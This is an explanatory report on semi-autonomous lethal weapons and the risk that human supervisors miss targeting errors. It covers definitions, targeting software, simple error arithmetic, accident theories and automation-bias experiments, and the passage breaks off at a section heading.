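# Semi-autonomous lethal weapons and the risk of undetected consequential errors

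## What a semi-autonomous weapon is, and what it means for an error to go undetected

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what a person has selected, although machines may do much of the finding, classifying and steering. Robert Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, traces American semi-autonomous weapons to May 1943 in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. That month "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that homed in on the sound of German submarines, was first used in combat. GPS-guided bombs and many current attack drones are also semi-autonomous. The main check on a machine's mistake in all these weapons is a supervisor, meaning anyone who approves, watches or can stop an attack. This check works only if the supervisor notices the mistake in time.

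### Who selects the target

The best-known definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It is unclear whether an updated version has been published. The definitions below are from the January 2023 version.

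A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. One example is the CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The aircrew chooses a group of armoured vehicles, but no person chooses the individual vehicles to attack. The bomb guides itself over the group and releases 40 small munitions, which use laser and infrared sensors to select individual vehicles across an area of up to 15 acres (about six hectares). Work explains that the Pentagon still counts such weapons as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group.

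An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets this definition. The crew that launches a Harpy does not need to know which radar it will hit.

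Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that choose and attack targets themselves but are designed to let a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system works this way in its automatic mode, which is meant for raids with too many aircraft or missiles for human operators to handle one by one. Usage outside the Pentagon varies. For example, the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) applies "semi-autonomous" to weapons "on the loop", meaning that a person watches and can intervene, whereas the Pentagon's directive classes such weapons as autonomous if they pick their own targets.

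According to Work, a person using a semi-autonomous weapon chooses the target before activating the weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses the target itself after a person activates it. The hardware can be identical. A semi-autonomous weapon may detect, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that a weapon's class depends on both what it can do and what its users let it do.

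What counts as selecting a target is less clear. A "specific target group" must be a discrete one, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks; a model of tank is too general. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive doesn't specify whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. It also classes homing munitions that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that the users' procedures "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are within the seeker's view when it switches on. Such procedures can't rule out that a civilian truck may drive into view.

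For the study of errors, the larger gap is that the definition specifies who selects the target but not whether the selection is correct. The directive does require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the target. If an operator mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and the missile hits the bus, the missile has worked as a semi-autonomous weapon should.

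### Software that recommends targets

Target-recommendation software finds, ranks or proposes targets for a person to approve. It is one kind of decision-support system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates these systems back to the 1970s. Early versions ran on decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Newer ones learn from large datasets. Image models pick out soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds, and other models sift radio traffic, telephone calls and social-media posts. MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir, merges data from satellites, radars and acoustic detectors and, by the company's account, can alert an operator when conditions the operator has set are met. In March 2026 the Pentagon made another such product, the Maven Smart System, a formal program of record. CSIS describes it as intelligence and targeting software that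 the US military uses.

None of this software fires anything, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Bondar and Mande would count any software that can select and engage targets without a person as an autonomous weapon, because they think the decision to kill is moving from the drone or missile to the software that commands it. Their wording would still leave out software that waits for a person's approval. Yet such software puts the supervisor in much the same position as a semi-autonomous weapon does, because in both cases a person must judge whether a machine's proposal is right. The two are often used in sequence. The software proposes a building, an officer approves it, and a GPS-guided bomb flies to the coordinates. Formally, an operator selected the target, though the software may have done the selecting and the officer only consented. If the building is the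 wrong target, the bomb's accurate guidance does not correct the error.

Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another. The two cases here clearly differ in the time available. An analyst who studies a building for several days has more chances to find a mistake than a Patriot crew facing an apparent incoming missile.

### The steps of an engagement

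Militaries call the sequence from first detection to attack the "kill chain". Suppose a drone films a truck under some trees, and software marks the truck as a rocket launcher.

| Step | What happens | Can a person still stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The drone's camera picks up the truck. | Yes |
| Classify | Software or an analyst labels it a rocket launcher. | Yes, by rejecting the label |
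| Check | Staff compare the label with other evidence, such as older images, intercepted calls and lists of protected sites. | Yes |
| Approve | The supervisor selects the truck as a target. | Yes, by refusing or by asking for more evidence |
| Release | A crew fires or drops the weapon. | Up to this moment, yes; afterwards only with some weapons |
| Impact | The weapon strikes. | No |
| Assess | Analysts review what the weapon hit and with what effect (battle damage assessment). | No, though they can prevent a repeat |

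Weapons differ most at the release step. Nobody can call back a bomb that has no radio link. Operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a drone that carries a warhead and dives onto its target, flew it by hand until the final dive, so they could turn it away until late in the flight. The drone could also keep chasing a selected target after the link had failed. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path and complete the attack after losing the signal. An abort button therefore doesn't work if the radio link fails, for example because an enemy has jammed it.

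Designers can add a data link between a weapon and an operator, but the link has drawbacks. The Pentagon successfully tested LOCAAS, a small autonomous weapon designed to fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers, or a larger area if the search began closer in. Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high. Work writes that a data link could have solved this problem, but it would have raised the weapon's cost and created a new weakness to attack.

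The sequence of steps before impact may take only seconds against an incoming missile, which leaves time for no more than a quick check. Against a building it may take weeks or months, which leaves plenty of time to check, but the evidence can also go out of date.

### Kinds of error

The directive calls a wrong attack an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. The term fits some mistakes badly, since an officer who approves a strike on a clinic, thinking it is a barracks, does in one sense intend to hit that building. It is more useful to sort errors by what was false at the moment of the strike.

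One kind of error is misidentifying the target, as when the truck under the trees turns out to carry water pipes. People have long made this mistake. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentification caused about half of all the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted, and human operators made most of the misidentifications. He therefore expects AI to reduce such errors. Because weapons now land closer to where they are aimed, the choice of target accounts for more of the harm that remains. Half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) from the aiming point, while guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less on average.

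A weapon can hit the intended building after the building's use has changed. A building that housed a headquarters when an analyst entered it in a database may since have become a clinic or a school, which is the possibility at issue in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The software can match the building to its file correctly, and the weapon can hit it accurately, but the file is out of date. A supervisor who compares the image with the file will find that they match. Only new evidence about who uses the building now would expose the mistake.

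A supervisor can correctly approve a target, but the scene can change before the weapon hits. A school bus might pull up beside a correctly identified rocket launcher after approval, or the launcher might drive off and a family might park in its place. Better recognition software does not help unless a person or a machine checks the scene again after approval.

A **failure to engage a real threat** occurs when software labels a launcher as a farm vehicle, or a supervisor overrules a correct warning, and the launcher fires. Guarding against the other errors tends to cause this one, because a supervisor who demands more proof before each strike will reject more real targets as well as more false ones. The directive explicitly allows for this tradeoff. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission, so a force that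 never fired would not meet the standard.

### Whether and when someone notices

In the earlier example of the truck carrying water pipes, if an analyst spots the pipes before release, the attack stops and nobody gets hurt. At most, a log records the mistake as a rejected recommendation. If the attack destroys the truck, the driver's relatives, a journalist or the unit's own analysts may later establish what it was carrying, but they discover the error only after the harm. If nobody finds out, the unit's records list the truck as a destroyed rocket launcher.

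An undetected error is one that nobody notices before the harm is done, whether or not investigators later identify the truck. A supervisor who sees the pipes while the weapon is in flight has detected the error, but can prevent the harm only if the weapon can still be diverted.

Errors that nobody notices enter the records as successes, so a count of known errors is a minimum. A low count can mean either that a force makes few mistakes or that it finds few of them. Undetected errors can also recur, because nobody corrects the label, database entry or software that produced them. A missed threat is obvious at once if a missile gets through, but a launcher that a supervisor wrongly dismissed and that never fired may leave no evidence of the mistake.

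An error is consequential when it kills or injures people whom the attacker had no right or no wish to harm, destroys something they depend on, or lets a real attack succeed. This includes attacks on one's own or allied forces, which military reports call friendly fire or fratricide. A missile that hits an empty field has little consequence unless the field is in a neighbouring state that mistakes the explosion for an attack.

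Irreversibility is a separate property that can apply to the act or to the harm. The act becomes irreversible when nobody can stop or divert the weapon, which may be at release or seconds before impact. The harm is irreversible when no repair or payment can undo it, as with any death. Wrongly destroying a bridge is a consequential error, but the harm is reversible because engineers can rebuild the bridge. The errors of most concern are those where nobody notices that the weapon will cause irreversible harm until it is too late to stop or divert it.

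Supervisors miss errors for ordinary reasons, such as haste or a blurred image, and for reasons that come with automation. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other available evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Wood and colleagues list it among the more common objections to decision-support software. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. *Shared-cause failure* is when several checks fail together because they depend on the same faulty data, software or assumption. For example, if three officers in turn compare the truck with the same mislabelled image, they have in effect made only one check.

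## How many errors get past a supervisor: the arithmetic and the accident theories

The number of wrong targets that get past a supervisor is the product of three quantities:

undetected errors = recommendations × error rate × share of errors the supervisor misses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software recommends 1,000 targets and 2% of them are wrong. A supervisor who catches 90% of the 20 wrong targets lets 2 through, while one who catches 50% lets 10 through. Five times as many wrong strikes go ahead in the second case, although the software is equally accurate in both. This calculation covers only targets that the software proposes, so it leaves out errors such as a real missile launcher that the software overlooks and nobody reviews.

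If supervisors also reject 5% of the 980 sound targets, they make 49 mistaken rejections on top of the 18 correct ones. Almost three-quarters of their 67 rejections are mistaken, even though they judge 95% of the sound targets and 90% of the wrong ones correctly, because sound targets outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. The table shows the same calculation for less careful supervisors and for better software, again with 1,000 recommendations and invented rates.

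| Software's error rate | Wrong targets caught | Sound targets rejected | Wrong targets approved | Rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 2 | 49 of 67 (73%) |
| 2% | 50% | 5% | 10 | 49 of 59 (83%) |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 10 | about 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 0.2% | 90% | 5% | 0.2 on average | about 50 of 52 (97%) |

A commander who looks only at the rejections in the first row would conclude that the supervisor mostly gets in the way. The supervisor can most easily look better by objecting only when the evidence is overwhelming, as in the third row. Half of the objections are then right, but 10 wrong targets get through instead of 2. The commander may well see this as an improvement, because a mistaken rejection can come to light when the launcher fires the next day, while the extra wrong strikes may be recorded as successes. With better software, an even larger share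 of objections is wrong. In the last row, a supervisor as careful as the one in the first row is wrong in 97% of objections.

A steady 2% error rate is also a simplification, because errors may come in runs. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in AI coding agents, which are very different from weapons. In one set of coding sessions and one benchmark of multi-step tasks, models that took account of an agent's earlier errors predicted later ones better than models that ignored them. The analysis was exploratory, and one of the test sets contained only 52 errors. The proposed mechanism is that an agent misreads a failed test, edits the wrong file, and then relies on the misleading result. Targeting software could produce similar runs if, for example, one wrong map layer fed a dozen recommendations in an afternoon. A supervisor who found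 one of those errors would have good reason to recheck everything that came from the same source.

### How much time a reviewer has

The share of errors that supervisors miss depends partly on how much time they have for each check. Two figures often quoted about the Maven Smart System are 1,000 targeting decisions an hour and 20 people doing the work of 2,000. Twenty people have a combined 72,000 seconds in an hour, which would allow 72 seconds per decision. If two people had to check each target, each person would have 36 seconds per target. A single officer who had to approve all 1,000 would have 3.6 seconds for each.

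Both figures go back at least to Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates this result to 2022. The result compares staff numbers, so it does not show how fast the 20 people reviewed targets or whether they made more or fewer mistakes than the larger team.

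The 1,000 decisions an hour were a goal of army leaders and included decisions to dismiss a target. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, also presented the number as a "new vision for units" in his keynote at the 2025 GEOINT Symposium. Ten months later, Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) cited him for the claim that Maven can currently make 1,000 decisions an hour, which the keynote does not support. The 72 seconds are therefore the time reviewers would have per decision if a single cell of 20 had to meet the army's goal on its own.

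Reported wartime rates are lower. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran war and 13,000 in the first month. If 20 reviewers had been on duty around the clock that first day, they would have had almost 29 minutes per target. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. At 5,000 a day, the same 20 reviewers would have just under six minutes per target. Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up.

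These averages are rough, because staff can prepare targets long before a war and can look at many that nobody ever strikes. In an interview that Democracy Now! replayed, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells Maven, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas in a more recent conflict one person planned twice as many in two weeks. By those figures, the work per target would have fallen from between one and three person-weeks to about five minutes, assuming 12-hour days with no days off. Sankar has an interest in making the software look productive. But if the claim is even roughly right, most of the checking that people did in 2003 has either moved into the software or disappeared.

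Time pressure also makes the terms of the formula depend on each other. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and catches 90% of errors, while a glance catches 20%. Twenty people can properly check 120 targets an hour. If the software recommends 120 targets an hour and 2% are wrong, the checkers miss an average of 0.24 errors an hour. If it recommends 1,000, they can only glance at the other 880, and they miss about 14. About 60 times as many errors get through, with only about eight times as many recommendations. These numbers are invented too, but missed errors will rise faster than recommendations whenever the number of recommendations grows faster than the number of staff who check them.

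### When a second reviewer helps

A second reviewer can reduce the number of undetected errors. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both (0.1 × 0.1). The 20 wrong targets in the first example then lead to 0.2 undetected errors on average instead of 2. Independence means that the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error that the first one missed as to catch any other error. In practice, the second reviewer is often less likely to catch the errors that the first one missed.

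One reason is shared evidence. If an old file still lists a school as a headquarters, the second reviewer will find that the image matches the file, just as the first did. If 5 of the 20 errors are of this kind, a single reviewer who misses 10% of the other 15 lets through 6.5 errors on average. Two reviewers let through 5.15, and ten reviewers would still let through 5. In general:

undetected errors = recommendations × error rate × [s + (1 − s) × mᵏ]

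Here *s* is the share of errors that nobody can detect from the shared evidence, *m* is the share of the remaining errors that each reviewer misses, and *k* is the number of independent reviewers. Adding reviewers reduces only the second term. Reducing *s* requires new evidence, such as a recent photograph of the playground.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan as an example of shared-cause failure. The plant had 13 backup generators in case of a power cut, but they stood on low ground behind a 30-foot flood wall. In 2011 an earthquake cut the grid power and sent a wave more than 40 feet high over the wall, and 12 of the 13 generators failed together.

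Reviewers who use separate evidence may still not be independent. The errors that one careful person misses tend to be the difficult ones, such as a misidentified truck half hidden by trees, and the next person is likely to miss them too. People may also take less care when they know that someone else will check. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that backup systems can encourage risk-taking in this way. If two reviewers relax until each misses 30% of errors, together they miss 9% even if their misses are independent, which is hardly better than one careful reviewer who misses 10%.

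Scharre describes a case that shows what an independent check looks like. In 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov had no better sensor, but his check was independent of the satellites because it relied on what he already knew about American strategy.

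The other case is from the 1999 Kosovo war. The crew of an American F-15E fired a remotely steered weapon at coordinates that an operations centre had supplied for a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's infrared camera became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar. The live picture gave the crew new evidence, and they could act on it because they could still divert the weapon after release.

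### Scharre's argument about speed and damage

Scharre's main concern is a faulty weapon's "damage potential", the harm it can do before a person stops it. This depends on the hazard of the task, which is greater for a 2,000-pound bomb than for a taser, and on how long a failure lasts before it is corrected. It also depends on how quickly the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. A supervisor who needs 30 seconds to notice a fault and press a button can prevent most of the damage from a weapon that fires once an hour, but very little from one that fires every second.

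Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars and supposes that all of them share a fault that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM, a semi-autonomous missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the crew has already chosen. It has little time or space to find a wrong target, and the crew can stop firing if one missile goes astray. The autonomous Harpy drone can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, which makes a mistake more likely, but each Harpy can hit only one object.

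The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles. The semi-autonomous one needs a controller to approve each target, and the controller can refuse all further attacks after the first mistake. The autonomous one could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If a military had a hundred such drones with identical software, all of them could make the same mistake at once. Scharre thinks this is much less likely with people, because thousands of soldiers rarely make the same mistake in the same way. He therefore regards a human supervisor as a "circuit breaker" that stops one failure from leading to the next.

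This is a good argument for preferring semi-autonomous weapons when the fault is obvious. It is weaker for undetected errors, because the controller in Scharre's example can stop the drone only after learning that the first attack was a mistake. Suppose a force strikes 100 targets a day on the advice of software that is wrong 2% of the time, and supervisors catch half of the errors. It then hits one wrong target a day. If nobody finds out for a month, it hits 30, far more than a single runaway drone with six missiles could. A person approves every strike and has plenty of time between strikes, but nothing prompts anyone to use the circuit breaker. Scharre takes the comparison from stock exchanges, which halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but a strike on a wrongly chosen building sets off no such signal.

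Differences in human judgment protect against repeated mistakes only if supervisors judge for themselves. If a thousand officers accept the same wrong label from the same software, they will all make the same mistake. Scharre acknowledges part of this problem. His comparison assumes that supervisors have enough information to make a real decision, and he warns that too much trust in the machine, as in the Patriot's 2003 shootdowns of friendly aircraft, leaves the human a supervisor "in name only".

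### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are both complex, so their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

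His standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their pipe closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, but it stuck open and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators faced some 2,000 alarms, and took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Each fault was minor and preventable, but nobody had planned for the combination.

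How well Perrow's theory fits a semi-autonomous weapon depends on the weapon and how a force uses it. An air-defence crew with seconds to respond to several radars and an automatic fire mode works in the kind of complex, tightly coupled system that Perrow described. Targeting software is also complex, and Manson counted more than 179 data feeds going into Maven. But an attack on a building that analysts have studied for weeks is loosely coupled, since anyone can ask for a delay. The theory would predict fewer unstoppable accidents there. It would also predict more of them as forces remove the slack, and with it the time in which somebody could notice a mistake. Whitworth reported that in an exercise Maven had cut one targeting cell's time from first detection to engagement from hours to minutes.

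The theory is less helpful with a mistake as simple as an out-of-date record. When an analyst fails to update a file and three officers rely on it, no parts interact in surprising ways. Officers who approve a strike from an old file also have no sign of trouble, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island knew within seconds that something was wrong but could not tell what. Extra time helps the officers only if they use it to look for new evidence.

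Scharre adds that even very rare failures become likely when there are enough opportunities for them. A weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces at each encounter would attack them about 100 times in a million encounters. The true rate may also be hard to know. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. A thousandfold error in the first formula would matter more than any plausible difference between two supervisors.

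The more optimistic view is high-reliability theory. Its supporters point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with few accidents. They attribute this to constant training, backup checks, a culture that expects failure, and learning from mistakes and near misses. Scharre's best example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for submarine safety. The navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, when it started the programme. By 2003 it had lost only one more, a submarine that SUBSAFE had not certified.

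The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in a table that UNIDIR reprints. High-reliability theorists think backup checks make a system safer, while Perrow's side argues that they make it harder to understand. High-reliability theorists also expect organisations to learn from accidents, but Perrow's side expects blame-shifting and faulty reports to prevent this. Perrow's side also doubts that safety ever comes first. UNIDIR gives the example of a commander who, to surprise the enemy, prefers radio silence to a link that would let an operator monitor an autonomous weapon and shut it down.

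For targeting, the dispute over learning is probably the most important one. A navy always finds out when it loses a submarine, but even a force with a strong safety culture cannot learn from a wrong strike that nobody knows about. High-reliability methods should therefore work best in exercises, where the organisers know what each practice target is. In a similar case that Probasco describes, soldiers working with Maven noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and its developers then improved it. In war, high-reliability methods would need an equally reliable way to find out what a strike hit. If high-reliability theory is right, a force that starts to investigate its strikes properly should first report more errors and later make fewer. Perrow's side would instead expect defensive reports and little later improvement.

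### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge focused on the person in the control room rather than on whole systems, as Perrow did. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discussed mainly chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate, including failures of the automation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) summarizes Bainbridge's idea of an irony as a solution that expands a problem instead of solving it.

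The central irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than an operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot repeat the computer's work in real time, since the computer is faster and takes more factors into account, so the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgment was too poor for the task, it's unclear how reliable that check is. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

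Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade without practice, so a former expert who has only monitored for years may be a novice when an emergency comes. Operators also need time to work out what the plant is doing, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do so.

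Bainbridge's argument implies that as targeting software improves, supervisors will miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Suppose the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, so that 1,000 recommendations contain 2 wrong targets instead of 20. If supervisors still caught 90% of them, the number of undetected errors would fall from 2 to 0.2. But if they came to trust the software and caught only 50%, it would fall from 2 to 1, so software ten times as accurate would only halve the number of wrong strikes. Whether supervisors' attention drops that much is a question for experiments.

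A targeting cell may be more like the log-keeping example than the silent display. Someone who approves recommendations has something to do every few minutes, but can click "approve" as inattentively as an operator copies down a temperature. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Recommendation software usually doesn't, because a wrong target appears on the screen in the same format as a right one. Bainbridge's reasoning also implies that analysts who only check the software's suggestions will gradually get worse at finding and identifying targets themselves, a skill they need to notice a bad suggestion.

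Supervising targeting can be easier than running a chemical plant because there is sometimes more time. The plant operator's task is impossible because the operator has to check the computer's decisions as fast as it makes them. A targeting supervisor who has a day to decide can check a recommendation without retracing how the software compared thousands of images. The supervisor can order a new photograph, ask someone who knows the street, or find out who has used the building since the last entry in the file. With 72 seconds, the supervisor can do little more than decide whether the recommendation looks reasonable.

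## Experiments on people who supervise automated aids

People who supervise automated aids miss many of the aids' mistakes, as Bainbridge predicted. Psychologists have measured this since the early 1990s, mostly with students at simplified flight or combat simulators. In some experiments participants catch nearly every failure, while in others they abandon correct judgments to follow random advice. A few studies find people rejecting advice that is better than their own judgment. The results vary with what else people have to do at the time, how rare the mistakes are, and whether the aid only presents information or recommends an action.

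### Watching an aid that usually works

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people spent four half-hour sessions on a desktop flight simulation. In the main experiment, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system faults. They were supposed to catch the faults the routine missed. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people whose routine switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes.

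*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the same experiment. The participants were 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Four meters showed temperatures and pressures, and 16 faults occurred every ten minutes. When the routine caught a fault, a red light came on and the computer fixed the problem within four seconds. When the routine missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, but also warned them that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

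In the constant condition, the routine caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). In the variable condition, it switched between these two levels, so average reliability was the same in both conditions. People in the variable condition soon caught more than 80% of the routine's failures, while detection in the constant condition stayed low. The researchers then turned the routine off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group improved but never reached the level of the variable group, although the two groups had performed similarly in practice without automation.

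It made no significant difference whether a constant routine missed two faults per block or seven. This surprised the researchers, and it does not fit the idea that people check less because an aid is usually right. They suggested that people form an opinion of a device early and stop revising it if the device keeps behaving the same way. The groups were small, so the experiment may have missed a real difference between the two levels. But if the explanation is right, steady accuracy could make a supervisor less attentive even when that accuracy is poor, while software whose accuracy visibly varied would keep people checking.

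The other experiment in the 1993 paper limits how far this applies. When participants had nothing to do except watch the meters, they caught failures very well, whether or not reliability varied. So they were able to see the failures but looked elsewhere when they had other work. An officer who only reviews target recommendations is therefore in a better position than one who also handles radio calls and tracks aircraft. Complexity may matter too. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people noticed 50% of the small deviations that the researchers had planted in automated steering, 40% in automated monitoring and 25% in the more complicated fuel task. The researchers asked about these deviations only occasionally, so that participants would not look for them.

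### Following wrong advice

Automation bias takes two forms. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the aid gave no alert, and an error of commission by following the aid's wrong advice (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024).

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for both kinds of error in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students flew a basic flight simulator, and half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The researchers told everyone that the ordinary instruments were 100% reliable, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), so students with the aid could have checked all its advice. Yet on the monitoring task they did worse than students who had only the instruments. They missed events the computer had not flagged, and they followed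 some of its recommendations even when the instruments contradicted them.

Such an aid can still do more good than harm overall. Suppose people judge 90% of cases correctly on their own. With an aid that is wrong in 2% of cases, they judge 97% correctly when the aid is right and 40% when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises to about 96%, although they have become much worse at the cases where the aid needs a check. A force that counts all its decisions can correctly report an improvement, while an investigator who looks only at the aid's mistakes can correctly report that the supervisor has nearly stopped supervising.

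A weapons experiment produced a similar pattern. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain describe work on the controls for the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight. The navy expected that a single strike might involve up to 128 missiles. If a new target appeared, such as an air-defence launcher that had just switched on its radar, the controller would have to decide which missile to divert.

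Sixty-four engineering students chose on paper which missile to redirect to a new target, after about an hour and a half of training and a qualifying quiz. A grid listed the missiles, the targets and the time left to redirect each missile. In one of each student's two trials, shaded circles also showed the computer's rating of how well each candidate missile fitted the new target. For half the students, the computer's recommendation was wrong because they had received intelligence that its formula could not take into account, such as a warning that another target was likely to appear soon.

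Students decided significantly faster with recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. They gave significantly more wrong answers when the recommendations were wrong than when they were right. Overall, students were about as accurate with recommendations as without them. Cummings and Guerlain caution that their test does not establish cause and effect. The students with wrong recommendations also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, so their problem may have been harder. Even so, the designers removed the recommendations from the next prototype. The computer would still work out which missiles had enough fuel and the right warhead, but a person would choose among them without a ranking.

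The students already had the information that exposed the computer's mistake, unlike an officer who relies on an out-of-date building record.

### Information or a recommendation

The Tomahawk designers let the aid narrow down the options but not recommend one. Other experiments support this choice. Cummings and Guerlain cite work by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no aid, those given accurate advice did better and those given wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the state of the aircraft and leave the choice of action to the pilot.

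Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, tested two kinds of automated aid in a targeting exercise. Eighteen participants had to match enemy units with the friendly units best placed to attack them. Some aids organised the relevant information, while others recommended pairings. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time. Correct aids saved time. At 80% reliability, mistaken recommendations reduced accuracy more than mistaken information did, whereas at 60% both kinds of mistake reduced it. One likely reason for the difference at 80% is that people who have to turn information into a decision still handle the raw data, and so may notice that something does not fit.

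*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of the work, routine performance improved, but people coped worse when the automation failed and understood the situation less well. These harms were most likely once automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. Software that ranks targets and proposes a weapon for each is past this point, unlike a map that shows where a radar signal came from.

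The main variable in this meta-analysis was how much of the task the machine did, not how often it was right, although people often cite the study as evidence that more reliable aids make recovery from failure worse. The evidence on reliability itself is more mixed. The flight-simulator experiment found no significant difference between constant routines that caught 56% and 87.5% of faults. Research on rare events gives a better argument for expecting trouble with very reliable aids.

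### Why people miss rare errors more often

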